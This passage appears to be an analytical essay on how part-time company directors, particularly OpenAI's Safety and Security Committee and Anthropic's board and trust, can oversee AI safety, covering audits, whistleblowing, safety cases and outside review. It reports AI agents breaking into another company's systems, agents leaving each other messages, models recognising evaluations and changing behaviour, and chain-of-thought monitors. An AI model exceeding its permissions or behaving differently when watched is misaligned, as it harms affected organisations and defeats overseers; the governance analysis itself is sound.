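Who discovered the attack is still in dispute. In July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had found the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both versions could be partly true, since OpenAI could have noticed unusual activity internally without realising that its agents had attacked another company. Either way, a director who asked on 15 July whether any model had recently broken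 into another company's systems would probably have been given an honest but incorrect answer of "no".

### When the Safety and Security Committee heard

The first public sign that the SSC knew about the attack came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first post about it that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would take its completed findings to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group.

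All these statements concern what happened after the company understood the attack. They leave open whether anyone told the committee about the message board in May, the alert in June or the employees' emails. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed as each incident came to light and what the committee had done in response.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is an observer on the company's board and may see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. This helps only if the information reaches that board. As chair, he could also ask for more, but he would need a reason to ask about a message board that nobody had mentioned.

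Asking also takes time, and the SSC's members have other jobs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, although OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety". The safety researchers do work in the business, but it would be worrying if the Foundation also left the reading of safety reports to the business.

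Some warnings seem to have reached OpenAI's board. In November 2026 five people told Reuters that staff concerns about security had gone to executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The concerns included overly broad access to internal research documents and poorly checked software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate, restricted systems. These warnings were mainly about spies and careless insiders, which directors with experience of ordinary companies would recognise. The same directors would have found it much harder to make sense of a report that AI agents had begun leaving each other messages.

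OpenAI has disclosed a good deal more about its models since September, but little about its directors. That month it revealed six further incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The court has not yet tested these allegations. Pusateri said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major developer faces (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

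OpenAI's first annual public report on its mission would be a natural place to explain what the committee knew. The company promised these reports when it restructured in October 2025, so the first was due about a year later, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover the committee's role in the decisions that led to the attack, its staff and funding, and every time it used its authority.

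OpenAI has changed how staff raise alarms. In August it promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. It now expects responders to the most severe automated alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have reversed the decision to carry on on 27 June, because the person on call would have had to justify continuing rather than stopping.

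OpenAI's description of these rules did not include a point at which responders must tell the SSC. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said only that the committee may oversee safety determinations. A company cannot call directors about every alert, but it could set a reporting trigger in advance that requires no judgement during an incident. For example, staff might have to tell the committee within a day of a model gaining access to a system outside its test.

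### An auditor who reports to the board

Schuett proposes giving the board its own internal audit team inside the company. This permanent team checks whether the company's ways of managing risk work. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, and senior managers do not control it.

Most listed companies divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". At an AI developer, researchers and product teams would form the first line, because they build the models and are responsible for the risks. Safety and risk specialists would form the second, advising the first line and challenging its decisions. Internal auditors would form the third. They would take no part in building or approving models, and would tell the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

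The distinction between a chief risk officer and a chief auditor is useful for directors who cannot judge technical work. A risk officer might report that a model is unlikely to help someone make a pathogen. The auditor would report how far the board can trust that conclusion. For example, the auditor might report that the staff who tested the model also built it, or that they left out a test that other developers run. Non-expert directors will often find the auditor's report easier to act on.

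Auditors could interview people privately, attend the meetings where staff interpret test results, and check whether teams do what the safety framework promises. Schuett thinks this last check matters because a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people deciding whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are. Without it, directors might believe the company fully follows a framework that it has only partly put into practice.

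A check of this kind might have helped OpenAI. Before the attack, the company had invested heavily in software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans. It used the software on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI later concluded that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without foreseeing the attack, an auditor could have compared a list of the evaluations with a list of those the software covered, and told the board that some were not covered.

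Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. Researchers and executives may find it annoying, and may resist it if they fear that it will expose flaws in their work. It could also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months by finding faults in the risk assessment. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and points to the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example somewhat overstates the benefit of an audit, since auditors might not have caught a factual error in a demonstration.

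Managers can also capture the auditors. Even if auditors formally report to the board, they work among the executives every day, and executives find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well.

The third limit is that few people know both auditing and AI, and auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. A company can teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett recommends doing both. Until that training is done, a board could receive a confident report from an auditor who understands the models no better than the directors do. Such a report would be worse than none if it stopped the directors from asking further questions.

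When Schuett wrote the paper, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so there is no direct evidence about how well one would work. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those findings may not apply to AI safety, because accountants know how to trace fraud, but nobody has yet established a standard method for auditing the safety of an AI model.

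### A safety chief who can call a director

A cheaper option is to let the head of safety speak to directors without going through the chief executive. Caputo's proposal for a protected safety team, described earlier, would work partly in this way. The head of safety is more likely to use this access if the meetings are regular, because having to request a private conversation signals a dispute. In a monthly meeting alone with the committee, the head of safety can mention a small worry before it becomes a large one.

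The safety chief should not be the board's only source of safety information, because whoever runs a system is badly placed to report its faults. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was not closely involved. In July a security firm called Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His first reaction was understandable, because they had just criticised his work. Directors therefore have good reason to hear about such findings from a second person as well.

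Access to the board is also of little use when the senior safety post is vacant. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. A board could ask to interview anyone who leaves a senior safety job, with no other executives in the room, because people who have already resigned have less to lose by being frank.

### Anonymous reports and the fear of using them

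Employees below senior management can reach the board through an anonymous reporting line, which Schuett suggests internal auditors should run. For example, an engineer might believe that a model is starting to seek power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to dismiss anyone who objects. The auditors could take the engineer's report to the directors without telling the research lead who made it. The details of a dangerous model would also stay inside the company.

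California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report them. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on what it is doing about it. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. Directors therefore receive these warnings whether or not the chief executive considers them important.

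The channel is slow, though, and fairly narrow. Even if the team that noticed the message board in late May had filed a report at once, the company could have waited until after the July attack to show it to the directors. The team might also have doubted that its observation qualified. SB 53 covers reports of breaches of the law itself and of dangers to the public from catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In May, agents leaving each other notes would not have looked like such a danger. To hear about small oddities early, a developer would have to invite reports that the law does not require.

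Personal contact can also work when official channels fail. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, used OpenAI's programme for outside researchers to report a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report made no progress until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded quickly. Like the employee in the hallway, Wardle got through because he had personal contacts, which most people with a warning lack.

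In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, which gave its staff a reason to wonder whether speaking up was safe. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three alleged that the company had used a pretext to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside safety researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and said he had never shared its intellectual property.

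The three then addressed the SSC directly, in an open letter that also went to the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff had previously been free to disagree openly and raise concerns, and that their own dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They have an obvious interest in this version of events, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping an open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones.

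Directors can act on the letter before deciding who was right about the dismissals. They could ask how many reports staff made in the three months before the dismissals and in the three months after. If the number has fallen sharply while the models have continued to misbehave, the committee should not take the drop as good news.

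## How non-experts can test what technical staff tell them

When a safety report reaches the board, the directors have to decide whether to believe it. The people who wrote it know far more about AI than most directors do, and they usually all work for the company. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a simpler form of this problem, in which a novice with no reliable opinions on a subject has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

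### Five kinds of evidence

The novice can listen to the experts' arguments but can rarely follow them all the way to the conclusion, because only another expert can check many of the statements. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman is warier of treating speed and polish as evidence, because a well-coached witness has those too. A board, however, often hears only one side, because staff settle their disagreements before the meeting and one of them presents the result.

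A non-expert director can also count how many other experts agree, but agreement is weaker evidence when those experts rely on one another's judgment. Suppose a director thinks there is an even chance that a model is safe. The head of testing calls safe models safe 90% of the time and unsafe models safe 30% of the time. If the head says this model is safe, the director's confidence should rise from 50% to 75%, because a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to get that answer. If four equally accurate colleagues reach the same view through separate tests, the odds that the model is safe become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, and the director's confidence should rise above 99%. If the four simply accept what the head of testing told them, it should stay at 75%.

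Goldman's rule is that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Colleagues who read the same data and answer to the same manager may not meet that condition, so five signatures on a report can be little better evidence than one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that an opinion must be independent to count. This objection has some merit, since people who choose carefully whom to follow are evidence that their leader is worth following, but it applies less to employees, who rarely choose their managers.

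Third parties can appraise the experts, either directly or by awarding degrees and other credentials. At an AI developer, credentials are evidence that the head of testing is a capable researcher, which the directors probably knew already, but not that a particular test was any good.

Interests and biases are easier for a novice to detect. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If every expert owns shares in the company, knowing about this bias doesn't help a director choose between them, but the director can still consider whether their advice favours their own interests. An employee who would profit from a launch and still recommends a delay deserves extra attention.

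Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check the prediction. A board could build a track record for its technical staff by asking them to write down forecasts before each release, such as how many ways around the model's safeguards outsiders will find in the first month. After several releases, the directors would know whose forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Skill at predicting small failures may not extend to rare disasters, though, and accuracy on older models may not carry over to a new one.

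Goldman points out that jurors cannot collect the track records of rival witnesses. Directors can collect them for technical staff, and they can also order a second test, hire someone to look for flaws in the first, or ask to meet the researcher who disagreed.

### Learning to talk with specialists

Goldman assumed that his novice would stay a novice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a stage between novice and expert, which they called interactional expertise: the ability to talk competently with specialists about their field without being able to do their work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested himself. He and a physicist answered the same questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide and two picked Collins.

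Directors with other jobs will not get that far. But Goldman also allows for a weak sense of "expert", meaning someone who knows the evidence and the main disagreements in a field, whether or not their own answers are right. A director could learn in a year which safety tests researchers distrust and why. Learning some of this from people outside the company would be better, because a director taught only by its staff will pick up their assumptions.

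### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose staff gave a new model 300 ordinary tasks, watched for any action it had no permission to take, and found none. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, though a director might reasonably take it as good news.

A model that misbehaves in 1% of its tasks has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 in a row without a failure. After *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, which would allow 100,000 failures a day if customers used the model 10 million times a day.

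The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 1%. To bring the limit down to 100 failures a day, staff would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. If 1% of attempts to get around a safeguard succeed, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

This assumes that the trials were independent and resembled real use. If staff wrote ten scenarios and ran each thirty times with small changes, they may have learned little more than from ten trials, in which case the limit would be about 26% instead of 1%. Directors can find this out without knowing how the model works.

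| Question for staff | An answer that should worry a director |
|---|---|
| How many trials did you run, and how many were really different? | "Three hundred, based on ten scenarios." |
| Who chose them? | "The team that trained the model." |
| Did you change anything after seeing the first results? | "We fixed the failures and ran the same test again." |
| Could the model tell that it was being tested? | "Possibly. We didn't check." |
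| What result would have made you recommend a delay? | "We hadn't decided that beforehand." |
| What did you leave out, and how do you know it doesn't matter? | "We only looked where we expected problems." |
| Who disagreed with the conclusion? | "Nobody put it in writing." |

Anthropic has itself raised the problem of models recognising tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and said they might do so more often than researchers believe. If that happened in the example, the board would learn mostly how the model behaves when it recognises a test, even from 300,000 clean trials.

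Asking questions like these can reveal important faults. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Among other things, it asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

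METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes several problems with the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

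METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and it agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment substantially on outside evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A director who had commissioned a customer survey could have asked how many people answered, what the lowest option was and whether anyone changed their mind after talking with the company.

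Staff can also answer a good question honestly and be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A director who asked in July how many incidents there were would have heard "three". It might have been more useful to ask how staff decided which transcripts to search.

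### Writing the argument down

Directors can ask better questions if staff set out their whole argument before the meeting. One way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Staff begin with an overall claim, break it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each one and list their assumptions. Directors may not be able to judge the evidence, but they can see which claims the conclusion depends on and ask who last checked each assumption.

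Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this form. Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, into eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge. In the four supporting claims that follow, Anthropic is less confident and rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

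Several modest reasons can together make a strong case, but only if no single mistake would defeat them all. Goldman makes the same point about experts who agree. A director could ask whether a model that was good at hiding its aims would undermine one of the four supporting claims or several. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not a disinterested reviewer.

The list of assumptions may be the most useful part of a safety case for a non-expert. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and it revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons upward, though still no higher than "low". If an earlier safety case had listed "the classifiers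 are running wherever we think they are" as an assumption, with the date of the last check, any director could have noticed that the date was old.

A safety case can also make a board overconfident. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer's staff could do the same, especially if the launch date is already fixed. A longer report doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages, and a board might do better to ask for a two-page list of the assumptions, ranked by how much damage would result if each were false.

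### Someone to argue back

A board can create the debate that Goldman's novice needs by paying an adviser to argue against the release. The adviser would read the safety case and the underlying results, write down the strongest objections and question the staff in front of the directors, who would then see which objections the staff could answer.

The adviser needs to be independent of the chief executive, so the board should do the hiring and pay the same fee whatever it decides. Even then, the adviser's objections are easy to dismiss because everyone knows the adviser is paid to object. Directors may also give the objections too much weight, since a skilled debater may embarrass a researcher who is right. They can guard against both mistakes by judging the answers more than the performance. If the staff cannot say why they tested only ten scenarios, that is a concern even if the adviser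 asked only because it was their job.

An adviser brought in for one meeting can criticise a test but probably cannot repeat it. To repeat tests, a board needs its own technical staff, perhaps two or three researchers whom the directors hire and only the directors can dismiss. In the example of the 300 trials, these researchers could write 300 tasks of their own and run them without telling the testing team. If they reached the same conclusion, that would be much stronger evidence than another sign-off from the testing team, because their results could have been different. Checking the company's conclusions in this way is different from internal audit, which would check whether the company follows its own procedures.

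The company's researchers would outnumber such a team many times over, and the team would depend on them for access to models and computing power. Its members might hope to work for the company one day, and skilled researchers may not want a job checking other people's results. A board could reduce these problems by borrowing researchers from universities for a year or two at a time, although they would need some of that time to learn how the company's systems work.

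### Outside review under Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes outside review. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In-house specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release.

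The board and the LTBT receive the report after that decision, together with the colleagues' criticisms. The criticisms help non-experts, who would otherwise have to guess where staff disagreed. The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only if a major reason for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose much of the same risk.

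Outside review is compulsory only when two conditions hold: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the second condition holds. Otherwise, Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review.

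The trust can close much of this gap. Since version 3.2, which Anthropic adopted in April 2026, the trustees have been able to request a public or private outside review of all or part of any risk report. They must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, while the board only has to be consulted. Trustees who suspect that Anthropic's assessment understates the risks can request a review without understanding the model themselves.

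The trustees' powers have limits. They can reject a reviewer Anthropic proposes, but they have no stated right to choose one themselves. The board can also amend the framework after consulting the trust, and the framework does not require the trust's consent. The board could therefore take these powers away if it found the reviews inconvenient, though it would have to publish the change.

Anthropic must choose reviewers who understand how safety tests can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be relatives or partners of anyone there. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so the directors may discuss the report weeks before they can read those comments. Anthropic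 says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

### What reviewers can see

METR's reviews show that what reviewers can find depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of it. Reviewers with only that access can find weak reasoning, but not a set of transcripts that the company has overlooked. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing.

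In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. A separate project that began earlier in the year also gave METR extensive private data, and its results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

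Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

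Directors are better placed than the public here because they can ask to read the evidence and to question METR without managers in the room. They should also ask about METR's own interests. Donations fund METR, which makes it more independent than a paid consultant, but AI developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It might therefore struggle to do its work if it angered every developer. So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

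### Does a board need its own AI expert?

In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues at Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm that advises large companies, doubt that most boards need a designated AI expert. They warn that other directors may defer too much to the expert, and would then raise fewer challenges in meetings and have less reason to learn about AI themselves. Suitable candidates are also scarce and often have ties to the industry. The lawyers recommend basic AI literacy for every director and regular briefings from managers and outside advisers. Delaware law generally lets directors rely in good faith on the expertise of both.

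This advice is sensible for a supermarket chain that uses AI to manage its stock but applies less well to AI developers. Gesser and colleagues say that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert director at only a very small percentage of companies, and a company whose whole business is training AI models is surely one of them. They also say that the difficulties should not put a board off a good candidate. Relying on managers for technical advice is a weaker safeguard when the board must find out whether those managers have underestimated a danger.

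Deference is still a serious worry, and the studies of bank boards described earlier suggest that experts can use their knowledge to support risk-taking as well as to prevent it. A board can reduce deference by how it runs meetings. For example, the other directors could write down their questions before the expert speaks, and the chair could ask the expert what would change their mind.

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in appointing AI researchers from outside management to its board, first Zico Kolter and then Paul Christiano. Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for accepting in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and called these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He argued that AI might soon automate AI research, while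 developers train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions.

Christiano does not think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he hopes to bring expertise to the SSC. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

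Two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are researchers, who can tell the other nine when a test is missing, why 300 clean trials prove little, and when a confident answer avoids the question. Having two also partly solves the problem of deference, because they can disagree in front of the other directors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between researchers from different fields, since both specialise in AI safety and may share its blind spots. A vaccine scientist or a security engineer might notice things they both miss.

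Kolter and Christiano's votes count for more on the committee than on the Foundation's full board. If both bodies decide by simple majority, the two need four more votes on the eleven-member board but only one more on the committee, which has four confirmed members and possibly a fifth. They have no vote on the board of OpenAI Group.

Expert directors also cannot analyse results that nobody sends them. No part-time director could read millions of transcripts or repeat every important test. Without staff of their own, Kolter and Christiano will depend on what OpenAI's employees choose to test and report, just as the bankers and lawyers who serve with them do.

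## The power to delay a release, and what it takes to use it

Directors who are unhappy with the evidence for a model's safety need to be able to stop the launch. On paper, OpenAI's SSC can do this. But when OpenAI's board used an even greater formal power in November 2023 and dismissed the chief executive, it had to take him back five days later.

### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Sam Altman was one of the directors who led it. Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) quoted Sarah Kreps, a government professor at Cornell, who did not expect the other members to have anything close to an equal voice. That September, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee,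 along with the full board, would also have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

These were internal arrangements until OpenAI restructured in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions set out in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI must now notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. According to The Independent, Kolter said at the time that the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

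The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also demand safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model falls within the risk thresholds that would normally permit release. This helps non-experts because they don't have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a member who learns that 300 clean trials came from only ten scenarios could vote to delay the release until better trials are run.

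An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because the release waits until the committee approves it. If the committee can only halt releases, the model goes out unless the members act in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which power applies in normal practice. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, fits the weaker power. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee "provides oversight" of those decisions.

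The committee's chair observes the board of OpenAI Group but may not serve as one of its directors. The chair therefore owes no duty to the Group's investors and has no Group board seat that they could take away.

Investors have some power over the directors who sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can remove its directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The threat of removal is fairly weak because, with the shareholdings of October 2025, the Foundation could vote its 26% against it. The other investors would then need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

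When the Group's directors and the committee's members decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore cannot argue for a launch on the grounds that investors are waiting for it. But the rule would still allow a director to argue that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful competitors to fulfil its mission.

The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. That would be a powerful right for a committee that wanted its own researchers, but it belongs to the full board, most of whose members also sit on the Group's board.

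### Two delays and no resistance

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, and that waiting for the answer had delayed the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

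His mention of a final review suggests that OpenAI does wait for the committee before releasing a model, which fits the stronger reading of the memorandum. But OpenAI has not disclosed which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or what was wrong with them. The committee could use the same formal power to delay a launch by three days to finish paperwork or by three months to fix a dangerous fault.

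The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee's judgement, they may have wanted more time themselves, or the members may have asked only for delays they expected managers to accept. Kolter was testifying under oath, but he was describing the record of a committee he chairs. His evidence shows that the committee does more than approve managers' plans, but not what would happen if Altman badly wanted to launch and the committee refused.

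Informal delays may be the more useful tool for non-experts. A director who asks for more data doesn't have to conclude that the model is dangerous or accuse anyone of carelessness, and staff can end the delay by answering. But a company in a hurry can give a bad answer, and directors then need to recognise that it is bad.

### Who slowed OpenAI down in 2026

OpenAI has delayed its own work several times since Kolter testified. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity ability in its framework.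 On 3 September it released Astra, the first model it had placed at that level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. It also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

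The SSC may have asked for some of these delays or approved all of them. But OpenAI did not mention the SSC in *Pacing model development* or *Path to Astra*, and Jain attributed the September decision to the company's own standards. These episodes show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes slow down, which is good news, but they provide little evidence about whether directors could make managers do so.

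Directors reviewing Astra would also have had few standards to judge it by. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated its framework since April 2025 and had never specified which safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. The company's leaders therefore had to choose the safeguards and judge whether they were good enough. In one set of tests, in which people or software tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI had others behind it. The framework gave no figure for an acceptable rate, so somebody had to decide whether this one was low enough. Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee until Christiano joined six days after the release.

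Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, approved of the September delay. But in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she asked whether the public could trust any developer to think about risk as the public would want with "a competitor breathing down their neck". In August she had argued that slowing down should mean taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

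Kolter similarly describes his committee's power as asking for a delay until the company has put certain safeguards in place. Such a condition suits non-experts better than a fixed number of days, since they rarely know how long a repair should take. But someone has to check that the company has met it, and part-time directors cannot easily do that themselves.

### Time, staff, money and scope

By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to run its grantmaking, but Not For Private Gain still knew of no staff working for the committee's part-time members. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

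OpenAI has a partial answer to this criticism. About 200 people there work on safety, according to testimony by Kolter that Lopatto and Field reported. The committee has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so its members can question almost any specialist they need. But those specialists work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. If the committee suspects its briefing is incomplete, it needs someone who doesn't work for those managers.

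Since the coalition's report, Christiano's appointment on 9 September has given the committee a second AI researcher and met the memorandum's requirement for another director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* complained that the appointment, made about six weeks before the deadline, was the bare minimum. The OpenAI Foundation said it was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano's expertise matters more than the timing, but he too works part-time for the committee.

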